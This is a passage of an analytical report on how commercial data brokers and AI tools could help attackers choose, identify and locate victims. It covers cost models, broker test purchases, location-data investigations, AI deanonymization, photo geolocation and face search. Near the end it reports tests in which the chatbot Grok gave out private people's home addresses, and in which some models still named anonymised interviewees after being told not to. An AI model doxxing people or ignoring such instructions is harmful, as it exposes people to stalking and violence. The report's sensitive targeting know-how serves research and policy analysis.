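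*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes terrorists as rarely pioneers but "often capable adopters". An analyst quoted in Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* says that armed groups in the Sahel already use offline AI tools to help drones avoid detection and to produce training material and press releases. Neither use involves software choosing whom to kill.

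Paterson and Khalil are more doubtful. They think domestic extremists won't match what armies can do, and that AI-enabled autonomous navigation still requires advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. Fishman partly answers this by arguing that AI turns mediocre engineers into good ones and people who can't program into builders. Coding is therefore a weaker barrier than it was. Testing a weapon without attracting attention is still difficult, and police foiled several of the recent domestic drone plots that Paterson and Khalil describe.

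The attacker Fishman describes would kill anyone of a certain appearance in a certain street, and so has little use for personal data such as names and addresses. The software selects victims on the spot, and the places where a community gathers are usually public knowledge. Under Kalyvas's narrower definition, this violence is indiscriminate. Data rules would barely affect such attacks, so Fishman's proposals concern the models and the targets. He wants Congress to make clear that deliberately adapting a model for violence counts as premeditation. He also wants companies that host open models to look for abuse, and likely targets to install defences.

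The argument that tolerance for error makes AI-enabled violence easier applies poorly to attacks on particular people. An attacker who wants to kill one judge fails if he kills the judge's neighbour. Tolerance for error helps only when the victims are interchangeable, and the less interchangeable they are, the more the attacker depends on good information.

### Personal data inside commercial models

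Khlaaf and colleagues, of the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, connect AI to the data trade more directly. They argue that the policy debate about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, has neglected the models' existing use in military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. In their view, the debate has focused instead on whether the models might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

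Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that AI has become "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists". Their argument starts from training data, which often includes personal information that companies scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Models retain some of this data, and researchers have recovered training data from models' answers alone. Attempts to remove a person's data from a model have sometimes made that data easier to reconstruct. Armed forces and their contractors are adapting commercial models for military work, and one contractor advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources.

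A 2024 US executive order restricted the sale of Americans' bulk personal data to hostile countries but did not cover models trained on such data. A government that can't buy the records might still obtain some of their contents by using a model trained on them.

The paper makes five recommendations. Policymakers should treat personal information in training data as a security risk, and the paper suggests removing it. They should require a documented chain of development for military AI, and find out whether armed forces can build their own models without commercial ones. Limits on the flow of sensitive personal data should extend to models trained on it. Governments may also need limits on the personal data they collect and process for intelligence, since they can buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

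The evidence Khlaaf and colleagues give for the link is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Their main examples of AI target selection are Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. They concede that neither is a foundation model, and offer them as a precedent for targeting that relies on personal data and error-prone predictions. They don't show that anything a commercial model learned in training has put anyone on a target list.

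What a model learned in training about a private person is likely to be patchy and out of date, so it is a poor source for someone's current address. A model that is given a purchased file or a set of web pages doesn't have to rely on its training for this information. In one of the paper's examples, someone used a commercial face search to find web pages about strangers and had a model infer their names and jobs from those pages. Removing personal data from training would not have prevented this, because the data came from the face search and the web.

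Training rules still have one advantage over the limits on use that Fishman prefers. A company can enforce limits on use only where it can see how the model is used, while information left out of training is missing from every downloaded copy. Neither approach stops someone who runs an open model on a data broker's file. The recommendation to restrict the flow of data addresses that case, and it makes sense even if models retain almost nothing about private people.

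### A simple model of an attacker's costs

The effect of making that file harder to get depends partly on information's share of an attacker's costs. Suppose the cost per victim is i + a + r, where i is the cost of information, a is the cost of the means of attack, and r is the expected punishment (its severity multiplied by the chance of getting caught), all expressed in money. Information's share of the total is s = i / (i + a + r). If the cost of information is multiplied by k, the total rises by (k − 1)i, which multiplies it by 1 + s(k − 1).

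The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. In both rows, information costs 50 at first and then ten times as much. The last column adds a substitute source that costs 80.

| Means and punishment (a + r) | Total at first | After a tenfold rise | After a tenfold rise, with a substitute at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,050 | 5,500 (9% more) | 5,080 (0.6% more) |
| 200 | 250 | 700 (2.8 times as much) | 280 (12% more) |

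In the first row, information is about 1% of the total, and even a drastic rise in its price hardly matters. In the second it is 20%, and the same rise nearly triples the total. Russell's argument bears on data rules because, if autonomy makes killing cheaper and distance makes the killer harder to catch, a and r fall and information becomes a larger share of the total. Founders Pledge puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000, and cites an estimate that AI could push the cost per death in war below $400. An attacker hiding from the police would face other costs, but data rules would have more effect if weapons were cheap.

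The substitute removes most of that effect. Nobody pays 500 for an address that is available elsewhere for 80, so the total in the second row stops at 280 however much the broker charges. A rule on one source can raise the price of information only to that of the next cheapest source. If another rule raised the substitute's price to 300, and no cheaper source remained, the total would be 500, twice the original. Rules that cover several sources can therefore raise the total much more than a strict rule on one.

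Restricting commercial data would hinder an attacker who wants many victims more than one who wants a single victim, provided that the attacker can't use bulk public records or leaked databases instead. Watching one person for a few days may be an easy substitute for buying an address, but watching a thousand people takes roughly a thousand times as much work. Relying on informers has a similar limit. Bulk records and leaked databases don't, because getting a thousand entries takes little more effort than getting one.

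AI could also lower the cap. If software that reads public records and old posts cut the substitute's price from 80 to 40, attackers would choose the substitute over the broker's data at 50 even without a rule on brokers, so the rule would add nothing to their costs.

### What the model leaves out

Some rules work without changing the price of information. If a broker has to verify its customers and keep records of their searches, it may charge the same as before, but the police can trace a buyer, which raises r. An attacker who switches from a broker to an anonymous leak may pay more but leave less evidence. If he watches the victim's house instead, a neighbour may notice him.

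Delay matters for similar reasons. A search that takes three weeks gives the police and the attacker's family longer to notice something, and some attackers will change their minds. A phone's location from three weeks ago is also little help in finding someone who moves often, such as a commander who sleeps somewhere different every night, though a home address is usually still right.

In the model, all the information is correct. If only half the records lead to the intended person, and the attacker bears the full cost of each failure, the cost per intended victim doubles from 250 to 500. That is a much larger change than the 12% from the capped price rise, which suggests AI might help attackers more by checking records than by making them cheaper. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% would cut the cost per intended victim from 500 to about 313. Fishman's attacker gains little from this, because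 he counts many of the errors as successes. The attacker's costs don't include the harm to people killed by mistake.

The model is least realistic in treating punishment as a price. An attacker who expects to die or wants to be famous may ignore the threat of prison, and an armed group may value one selective killing highly because, as Kalyvas argues, it frightens everyone else into obedience. The model gives the cost of an attack, not the number of attacks. A 12% rise in that cost stops only people who were already close to giving up, and nobody has measured how many such attackers there are.

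## What researchers and journalists found when they obtained the data

The prices in that model were invented, but several teams have approached data brokers as customers and recorded the real prices, what the sellers asked them, and how much the files revealed about the people in them. These tests show what a buyer can get. None of the teams observed an attacker buying or using the data, so the tests can't show how often that happens.

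### Named lists of US military personnel

The most thorough test purchase was a year-long study by a Duke University team, funded by the US Military Academy, of what brokers would sell about American service members. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team contacted 12 US brokers and bought from three. The team first wrote from a US web address with a deliberately vague name, then approached the same three sellers from a .asia address with a website hosted in Singapore. The report identifies the brokers only by number because some consider their sales process confidential.

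The team bought eight files, and every record included a name and home address. The last column lists some of the other data in the files.

| Seller | Buyer's web address | People in the file | Price | Also included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3 | US | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $1,000 | Email, branch or agency |
| Broker 3 | US | 5,000 friends and relatives of personnel | $1,000 | Email |
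| Broker 3 | US | 15,000 personnel | $3,250 | Email, 15 health conditions |
| Broker 4 | US | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $625 | Email, mobile number |
| Broker 6 | US | 4,951 active-duty personnel around Washington | $1,057 | Politics, religion, income, whether there are children at home |
| Broker 3 | .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans around Washington | $1,600 | Email, mobile number |
| Broker 4 | .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans | $600 | Mobile number, marital status, interest in gambling |
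| Broker 6 | .asia | 5,048 personnel and veterans near certain bases and Washington | $1,262 | Religion, ethnicity, ages and sexes of children |

The team paid a little over $10,000 for 49,999 records, at 12 to 32 cents each. Larger orders cost less per record. Broker 6 claimed to have email addresses for 107,372 active-duty personnel, and basic contact details for all of them would have cost about $6,400 at its rate for orders of that size.

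Even a hundredfold increase in these prices would add no more than about $32 per person to the cost of an attack, so a rule that only made the data more expensive would barely change that cost.

The lists would suit an attacker who wants to harm any member of a group, because the seller has already selected the group's members and the lists give their home addresses. They would be much less useful for finding one particular officer. Broker 4 claimed to hold 587,595 active-duty records, so a random sample of 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any given person in the database.

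### What the sellers asked

Five of the 12 brokers, including all three that sold to the team, had no real process for verifying a buyer with a US address beyond taking payment details. Broker 4 asked to confirm the team's identity by phone, but dropped the request when the team changed its method of payment. Broker 3 asked to see the marketing material the team would send to people on the list, but accepted the answer that there wasn't any.

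Other sellers were more careful. Two objected that the buyer had no website or was not a verified company. One location broker said it would not sell data around military bases, schools or abortion clinics. During a call, a second location broker seemed open to tracking military personnel, but then it stopped replying.

The Asian address made little difference. A salesperson at Broker 4 complained that the firm couldn't vet a .asia company, but withheld only the income and credit data and sold the rest. The broker later suggested taking 100,000 records at once.

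Broker 6 refused to sell health data about members of the armed forces, but the team had already bought such data from Broker 3. Voluntary standards would therefore protect people only if nearly every seller with the same records adopted them.

The test was a little less strict than it sounds, because the brokers could have seen that the buyers were linked to Duke. Sherman and colleagues gave the university's postal address for billing, their bank transfers named it, and the Asian website mentioned the affiliation, although they had no evidence that any broker looked at the site. A seller who noticed the university's name may have been less cautious. The study therefore shows that these brokers rarely asked who was buying, but not that they would have sold to someone with no visible link to a respectable institution.

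### How good the lists were

The researchers did not contact anyone on the lists, so they could not measure how many records were correct. Broker 3 promised at least 90% accuracy, but the checks it described covered only email addresses.

Some of the figures look wrong. In Broker 6's file of active-duty personnel around Washington, 72% were Republicans and 51% were women. In the armed forces as a whole, about 34% identify as Republican and about 17% are women, according to government and survey figures cited by Sherman and colleagues. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker had drawn on an unusual segment of the forces. The gap could also mean that many people on the list were not serving, and were perhaps the wives of people who were. Broker 3's active-duty file contained some people whose listed employer was a civilian agency, such as the Transportation Security Administration.

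Other fields were empty or contradictory. Broker 6 gave no religion for 52% of the people in its second file, and in some records the children listed by age and sex outnumbered the stated total. The health file listed one person as having all 15 conditions, from asthma to Alzheimer's disease.

A company mailing leaflets can tolerate such errors, but an attacker who chose victims from these lists would sometimes go to the home of someone with no connection to the military.

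### Free samples of phone locations

In Europe, journalists have obtained far larger files without paying. Since 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk have led investigations with media partners in several countries, using free previews that brokers offer to potential subscribers. By July 2026 the journalists had analysed 13.5 billion location records, according to Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026), which summarises a talk by one of them, Ingo Dachwitz. A Bundestag document describes a 2024 preview containing 3.6 billion locations from 11 million phones in Germany over two months. French television journalists received a free test set of more than a billion GPS points, nachrichten.fr reports.

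The files contain advertising IDs instead of names, so the journalists needed to find out how often they could identify a person from an ID.

Their best-documented attempt used two samples from Belgium. *Targeting the EU*, the main article, says the samples held about 278 million locations, and its companion piece, *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, dates them to a few weeks of 2024 and 2025. Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo told CPJ that a sample from a US broker covered two weeks of 2025 and contained about 100 million locations from about one million devices. That is an average of about seven locations per device per day, but the coverage was very uneven. An employee of a digital-rights group who gave the journalists her advertising ID appeared in the Belgian data only once.

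The journalists found 264 devices at the European Commission's headquarters, 756 at the European Parliament and 543 at NATO's headquarters. These counts may include visitors and contractors as well as staff. Brokers also sometimes attach fake advertising IDs to real locations to make a file look bigger, and the journalists warn that the 2.6 million IDs in their Belgian data may come from fewer devices.

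The journalists used these files to work out the home addresses of five current or former EU staff, three of them in senior positions. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their movements accurately. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, also reported this. A journalist at L'Echo found his own home and one of his holidays in the data, even though he had tried to avoid tracking.

In the Belgian test, the journalists carried out all three of an attacker's tasks. They selected phones that had been inside a chosen building, identified some of the owners, and located their homes and daily routes. They did this without spending money or hacking anything. The test is strong evidence that officials can be identified from location data that contains no names.

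However, the journalists chose which of the hundreds of devices to pursue, so the five people they identified don't give a success rate. They found it especially easy to identify people who lived in detached houses, so someone in a large block of flats is probably harder to identify. According to Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, netzpolitik.org also focused on security bodies and their employees to have more impact. That is a sensible way to get politicians' attention, but it makes the published cases weak evidence of how easily someone could identify an average person in the data.

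Journalists in the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Ireland reached similar conclusions with their own data. Meineck (2026) recalls in *Die Woche, als die Databroker Files weiter Kreise zogen* that journalists in Germany reconstructed the movements of people connected to the US military at Ramstein air base and the Grafenwöhr training area. Members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon about the danger to troops in May 2026, when there were already reports of hostile forces using such data.

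Another sample, with 380 million locations from 137 countries, also recorded which of about 40,000 apps the data was associated with, so an attacker could choose targets by the apps they used. According to *Databroker Files*, netzpolitik.org's page on the series, the sample led the journalists to a user of a gay dating app in Norway who was desperate not to be found.

### People the investigators already knew

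Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian investigative journalist, has lived in Germany since 2021. Swissinfo's *Egyptian repression targets journalist even in exile* reports that she has faced surveillance and threats there, as she did in Cairo. In April 2026, German media reported that a free sample of commercial location data showed her pattern of life, including her home and other places she visited. Mostafa worries that the Egyptian authorities may have used such data to track her. Nobody has shown that they did, and the Egyptian embassy in Berlin did not answer questions from the Committee to Protect Journalists.

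The data could only have helped someone locate her, since anyone who wanted to silence her had already chosen her and knew her name. A government could also have her followed in person. But the sample shows that a broker was giving away data that would have helped to find her.

Checking whether a known person is in a file is much easier than working out who owns an unfamiliar phone. Journalists who can ask someone where she lives and where she was last Tuesday can quickly tell whether they have the right device. Dachwitz had the same advantage when he found some of his own movements in a sample after allowing a weather app to track him, as did the Ukrainian soldiers in DW's documentary about the investigations, *Dangerous Apps* (2026), who recognised their own positions in the data. These cases are good evidence that the locations are real, but weaker evidence that a stranger could have interpreted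 them.

How much the investigators' head start weakens the evidence depends on what the attacker already knows. A lone man with a grudge may know nothing about his target's habits, but a state that has harassed a dissident for years may know nearly as much as her friends, so the head start is a weak objection in that case.

The lack of confirmed cases like Mostafa's is hard to interpret. Jurre van Bergen, a technologist who has worked with Amnesty International's Security Lab, told CPJ that tracking through advertising data, unlike spyware, leaves no trace on the phone. Victims and their lawyers therefore have little to examine, and attacks that relied on such data could easily go unrecognised.

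### Old data and known customers

The age of the data matters as well as its accuracy when locating someone. The newest Belgian sample dated from July 2025, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*, and the journalists published their findings later that year.

Paying customers may get more recent data. One location broker told the Duke team that its database held records between five days and three years old. The sellers in the European investigations advertised subscriptions with a constant supply of current locations, but the findings in Brussels rest on free previews, so the claim about subscriptions is unverified.

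Dachwitz said in his talk that the companies must have known whom they were dealing with. If so, they gave billions of records to journalists who were likely to expose them, which suggests that they did not think very hard about their customers. But vetting is not meant to catch journalists with a public employer. Duke's purchases from an obscure Asian address are a better test of vetting, even though the payments carried the university's name.

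Journalists found several of the sellers through a data marketplace in Berlin. The marketplace says it only introduces buyers to sellers and doesn't handle the data itself, which leaves any checks to the sellers. A year after the first German reports, netzpolitik.org found that location data sellers could still use the marketplace.

### Marketing labels and trackers on Army networks

Some researchers have examined the trade without obtaining anyone's records. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights group, warned that hostile states and other groups could use ad auctions to gather data on political leaders and military personnel. Its evidence included the 2021 Xandr catalogue with the segment for female journalists in Britain. According to CPJ, the same catalogue had a segment called "Journalists and News" and another for people interested in CPJ. The catalogue had more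 than 650,000 categories, according to the Bundestag document.

Segments like these could help someone choose targets. Wolfie Christl, who co-wrote the Irish reports, told CPJ that a buyer can get a list of the people in a category and use other data to narrow it down to individuals. Duke's purchases make that plausible, since American brokers sold it data on named people by occupation, religion and health. But the catalogue contains only labels, so it doesn't show how many people are in a segment or whether they belong there. Someone interested in a press-freedom group could as easily be a student as a reporter. The catalogue is also five years old, and Microsoft has since absorbed Xandr into its main advertising business.

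A US Army study, *Tracking The Trackers* (Master, Fox and colleagues, 2025), looked at the point where companies collect the data. It compared the 1,000 internet addresses that computers on the Army's unclassified networks in the United States requested most often in February and March 2024 with a public database of trackers. Of the 1,000, 212 existed only to collect data about users, and another 104 were ordinary websites that also had tracking code. Nearly half of the 212 measured how people used websites, and 57 were for advertising. Adobe ran more than a third of them, and TikTok ran one.

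This audit is not direct evidence about any of the three tasks. It counted addresses but did not measure the information sent to them or trace any of it to a broker. It also covered only addresses that the Army had exempted from a system that isolates web browsing, so it doesn't show how much tracking happened elsewhere on the network. Master and colleagues warn that one advertising company on the list is known for linking devices to each other and could connect a soldier's work computer to a personal phone, but they did not find that this had happened.

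The audit is more useful for prevention. The Army can't take back data that brokers already hold, but it controls its own network, and Master and colleagues say that minor changes to existing settings would block most of this tracking.

### Older tests that still hold

In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile-network records for 1.5 million people and found that four points in time and space were enough to distinguish 95% of them from everyone else in the data. Putting a name to a unique trail still requires knowing from another source where the person has been. The Belgian investigation showed that journalists could do this for some people with ordinary public information. It also showed that a person who appears in a sample only once has no trail to recognise, a limit that the 2013 figure doesn't reflect.

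In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington showed that a private individual could use the advertising system to follow a phone without buying a location file. They placed adverts that would appear on a particular phone only when it was near a chosen place, so each appearance confirmed the phone's location. Because the method required the phone's advertising ID and some knowledge of its owner's apps, it could help locate a person but not choose or identify one. Paul Vines, one of the researchers, told CPJ in late 2025 that this ability hadn't fundamentally changed.

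In 2019, in an investigation similar to the European journalists' later work, The New York Times examined location data from more than 12 million phones and, in its own words, "easily traced" a Washington Post journalist. A file of that size was remarkable at the time. Five years later, a broker gave German journalists a free preview with data on nearly as many phones in Germany, which has a quarter of America's population.

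## Experiments on AI that identifies and profiles people

The journalists who traced EU officials through location data that contained no names had to identify each phone's owner themselves. Several research teams have measured how much of this kind of work AI can do with posts, interviews, reviews and photographs. Their results therefore apply more directly to scraped material than to data brokers' files.

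Most studies that identify people by name report precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the people it should have identified that it identified correctly. If a system looks at 100 anonymous accounts, names an owner for 50 and gets 45 right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. The five wrong names are false matches. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer. A user who accepts only the most confident answers gets fewer false matches but misses more people.

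### Naming the person behind an account

A language model that can search the web can often identify the person behind an anonymous account for a few dollars. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each account. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

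They also ran larger tests without web search, in which software had to match each profile to the right one in a fixed pool. For comparison, they adapted a method that researchers used in the 2000s to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The last two columns give recall at 99% precision.

| Task | People to match | Size of pool | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
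| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One person's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The film test was hard because nearly half of the people had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for those people and 48% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

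People who publicly link their accounts probably reveal more than people who are trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases. They also simulated a search in which only one account in 10,000 had a match to find. Even then, the software found about 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

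In a later study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews about AI use at work, based on facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers and gave the interviews to 15 configurations of AI models. The best five named 47% to 48% of the people, averaging between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview. Two of those five used models that anyone can download. But among 1,250 real anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They had no list of the real interviewees' identities to check against, so the true number may be higher. The gap still suggests that most ordinary people who talk about their work don't reveal enough for an AI agent to name them.

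Removing names gives limited protection. Wen and Li ran standard masking software on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still solved 85% of them. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years.

The newest study, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could identify who wrote a single piece of text without using web search. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had ever published those reviews or their authors' names, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. According to the available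 cost records, all the experiments on human authors cost about $2,700. They covered more than 18,000 texts and several models, so the cost was around 15 cents per text.

These models identify people whose writing was in their training data. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 2% of comments by users with no other activity in the same forum over the previous year, and 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts there. Opus 5.5 did not correctly name the writer of any of the 91 stories by people it reported as unfamiliar. Someone who has written little online is therefore fairly safe from this method, while journalists, academics and outspoken activists are exposed, and they are more likely than most people to have enemies. An attacker who identifies a username would still have to link it to a real person.

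These results give some support to Khlaaf and colleagues' warning about personal data in training sets. A model can identify an author using what it learned in training, and deleting old posts won't remove that knowledge from existing models. Disguising the text helps only partly, as Opus 5.5's score fell from 17% to 10% when another model rewrote Reddit comments to hide their authors' style.

### Comparisons with older software and with people

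AI's advantage over older software shrinks when there is more data about the person. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix ratings. They gave AI agents a few slightly altered ratings from one user and asked them to find that user among 1,000. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older software and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them found the right user at least 97% of the time.

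A phone's location history is more like those ratings than a forum post, because it consists of rows of places and times. Older software can therefore probably already match a detailed location file. AI would mainly save someone from having to write that software, since Ko and colleagues gave their agents only general instructions in plain language.

Older matching software can't identify people from free text, but AI agents sometimes can. Ko and colleagues also picked 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing ones with recurring places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access produced 10 names that the researchers could corroborate. Because the histories were selected this way, 10 in 40 is a poor guide to how often the average user could be identified. In a separate test with 20 artificial cases, Claude 4.5 linked a nameless record to a specific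 person in 16 of them when it was asked only for ordinary analysis, not for an identity.

Direct comparisons of AI with people are scarce and not very good. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed 20 graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of scientific papers, with five possible authors for each. The researchers' first choice was right 11% of the time, while a language model's was right 42% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, so the human result is a very weak baseline. It also does not show how well a professional investigator would do, who would have more than an abstract to work from.

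### Inferring politics and other traits

Data brokers' marketing segments rest partly on guesses about people's traits, and language models can make similar guesses from what people write. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two widely used models on posts from Reddit and a debating site. Both could reliably infer a user's political alignment, even from discussions that weren't explicitly about politics, though they did better on topics closer to politics. The paper notes that tastes in drinks or music often correlate with religion and sexual orientation as well as politics.

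*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even relatively simple machine-learning software could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. Lermen and colleagues cite a more elaborate 2025 system, AutoProfiler, which used four AI agents working together to extract personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

These tools could help an attacker choose targets as well as learn about people already chosen. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an analysis of US military purchases of commercial data, points out that an analyst can have a model search a dataset for everyone with a given characteristic. Accuracy of around 90% is too low for this if the characteristic is rare.

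In a hypothetical city of one million people, 1,000 belong to a religious group. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the group and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Its list therefore includes 900 members and 49,950 of the other 999,000 people, so under 2% of the 50,850 names are correct.

The general formula is:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the group's share of the population, r is recall, and f is the share of everyone else that the classifier wrongly flags. In the example, p is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 5%, which gives a precision of 1.8%. For half of the flagged names to be correct, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

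The list is much more accurate when the group is large. If 300,000 of the million people supported a certain party, the same classifier would find 270,000 of them and wrongly flag 35,000 others, so 89% of the list would be right. Inferring traits from text is therefore much better suited to sorting people into large political camps than to finding members of a small minority. A test in which half of the subjects have the trait would not show this difference.

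### Finding where a photograph was taken

AI can also help locate people from their photographs. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model was much more accurate than non-experts at identifying where privacy-sensitive photographs had been taken. Non-experts are a weak baseline, since some investigators locate photographs professionally.

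Many of the tests in this field have a flaw that made general models look worse than they are. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in most benchmarks, between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. A system could therefore score well partly by recognising the photographer. When Jiang and colleagues removed this overlap from two of the benchmarks, two general vision-language models with no special training for the task moved up to first and second, and the specialised systems that had led the rankings fell to third and fourth.

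This matters more for who can locate people from pictures than for how accurately they can do it. An attacker who once would have needed a research tool might now do as well with a general-purpose model. But guessing the right city is far less precise than finding an address. A picture also shows only where someone was, which may be a hotel they have since left, so pictures taken at home are the more serious risk.

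### Searching millions of faces

The main public tests of face search, or one-to-many matching, come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people and measured two kinds of error. The false-negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false-positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate.

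The same software can run in two modes, which NIST calls identification and investigation. In identification, it reports only faces that score above a threshold. In investigation, it has no threshold and always returns its closest candidates for a person to review, even if the right face isn't in the database.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reported that it came first in most of the scenarios in the latest round, including searches of 12 million identities, and that its software made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. Another vendor, ROC (2025), reported that its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. A person checking one face per second without a break would need 139 days.

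Companies choose which results to advertise, and readers can't work out from a 40% fall how many errors remain. NIST tests software on its own sets of images, whereas a commercial face search depends on whether the company has scraped a picture of the right person, and the user may have only a blurred shot of a face in a crowd.

False matches increase in proportion to the size of the database, so even a tiny error rate produces them in a large one. Suppose the software makes one false match in every million comparisons. A search of 10 million faces then returns about 10 wrong people on average, and at most one right person. For only about one search in 100 to return a wrong person, the software could make no more than one error per billion comparisons.

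Because face search software returns similar-looking faces, a human reviewer may struggle to reject the wrong ones. Someone who already knows the age or home town of the person they are looking for can rule out most of them, so face search is more dangerous when combined with other personal data.

### Whether assistants refuse

An attacker could also ask an AI assistant for an address. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré, December 2025) describes a test in which the news site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok returned ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four workplaces. In a dozen cases it gave details of the wrong person, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

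The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classed Grok's disclosures of personal data as harm that had already happened rather than a risk. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that at least some of the addresses came from a data broker. In those cases, Grok made the broker's information easier to get.

Sherman also asked four other assistants, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, for a home address, and all of them refused. When asked where else such information might be, Gemini named specific people-search sites, while ChatGPT mentioned only general kinds of source. This test was small and informal, and the request didn't name anyone, so it is weaker evidence than Futurism's test of 33 names. Both tests are about a year old, and several of the companies have since replaced the models involved.

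Larger experiments suggest that refusals vary as much among one company's models as between companies. Wen and Li ran the 143 interviews again with an added instruction not to identify anyone. The average success rate at identifying people across 12 configurations fell from 75% to 22%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped naming people, but its Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half of them correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also fell to zero at its highest reasoning setting, while the older GPT-5 Mini, at its lowest setting, still named 58%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more successful at identifying people than it had been without the instruction.

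A system can find a person's name and still refuse to state it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had retrieved the right name but declined to give it in 62% of the interviews, and it usually went on to describe the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra had retrieved it in only 18%.

The product around a model also affects how often it answers. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer on about 1% of Reddit comments when they used one service and about 26% of the same comments when they used another. Anthropic could evidently make the model refuse more often, but providers of downloadable models have no such control. Lermen and colleagues are also pessimistic about refusals by commercial models, because much of identifying someone looks like ordinary searching and summarising.

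### What errors mean for attackers

High average accuracy is little help to an attacker who needs the right answer about one particular person, but an attacker who would accept any member of a group can ignore the doubtful cases. For six of Wen and Li's configurations, keeping only the answers the model rated as highly confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it rated its confidence at 25% or more. Errors therefore protect the members of a group less than the average figures suggest. However, these results are about identifying people by name, and they don't show that confidence scores would make a search for a rare trait reliable.

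The reliability of confidence scores also depends on the model. Fable 5.2's scores tended to be too low. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave an average confidence of 43% but was right about 5% of the time. An attacker who trusted an overconfident model would end up with a list that looked reliable but was mostly wrong.

Attackers of the kind Fishman describes, who don't mind killing the wrong people, lose less from such errors. But even they would gain little from the list in the invented city. Members of the religious group are 18 times as common on it as in the city as a whole, yet 98% of the names belong to outsiders. To get an accurate list, an attacker would have to check about 57 names for every member he found. If AI made checking less work, it would be easier to produce an accurate list.

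A state can use an inaccurate list in ways that a lone attacker can't, because it can take measures short of killing against very large numbers of people. Just Security mentions watchlists, extra border checks, refused immigration benefits and police visits. Its analysis warns of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer's output is correct, and adds that an analyst may fear blame for missing a suspect more than for flagging the wrong person. Officials with that fear have little reason to shorten a list with 49,950 wrong names.

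### People wrongly listed

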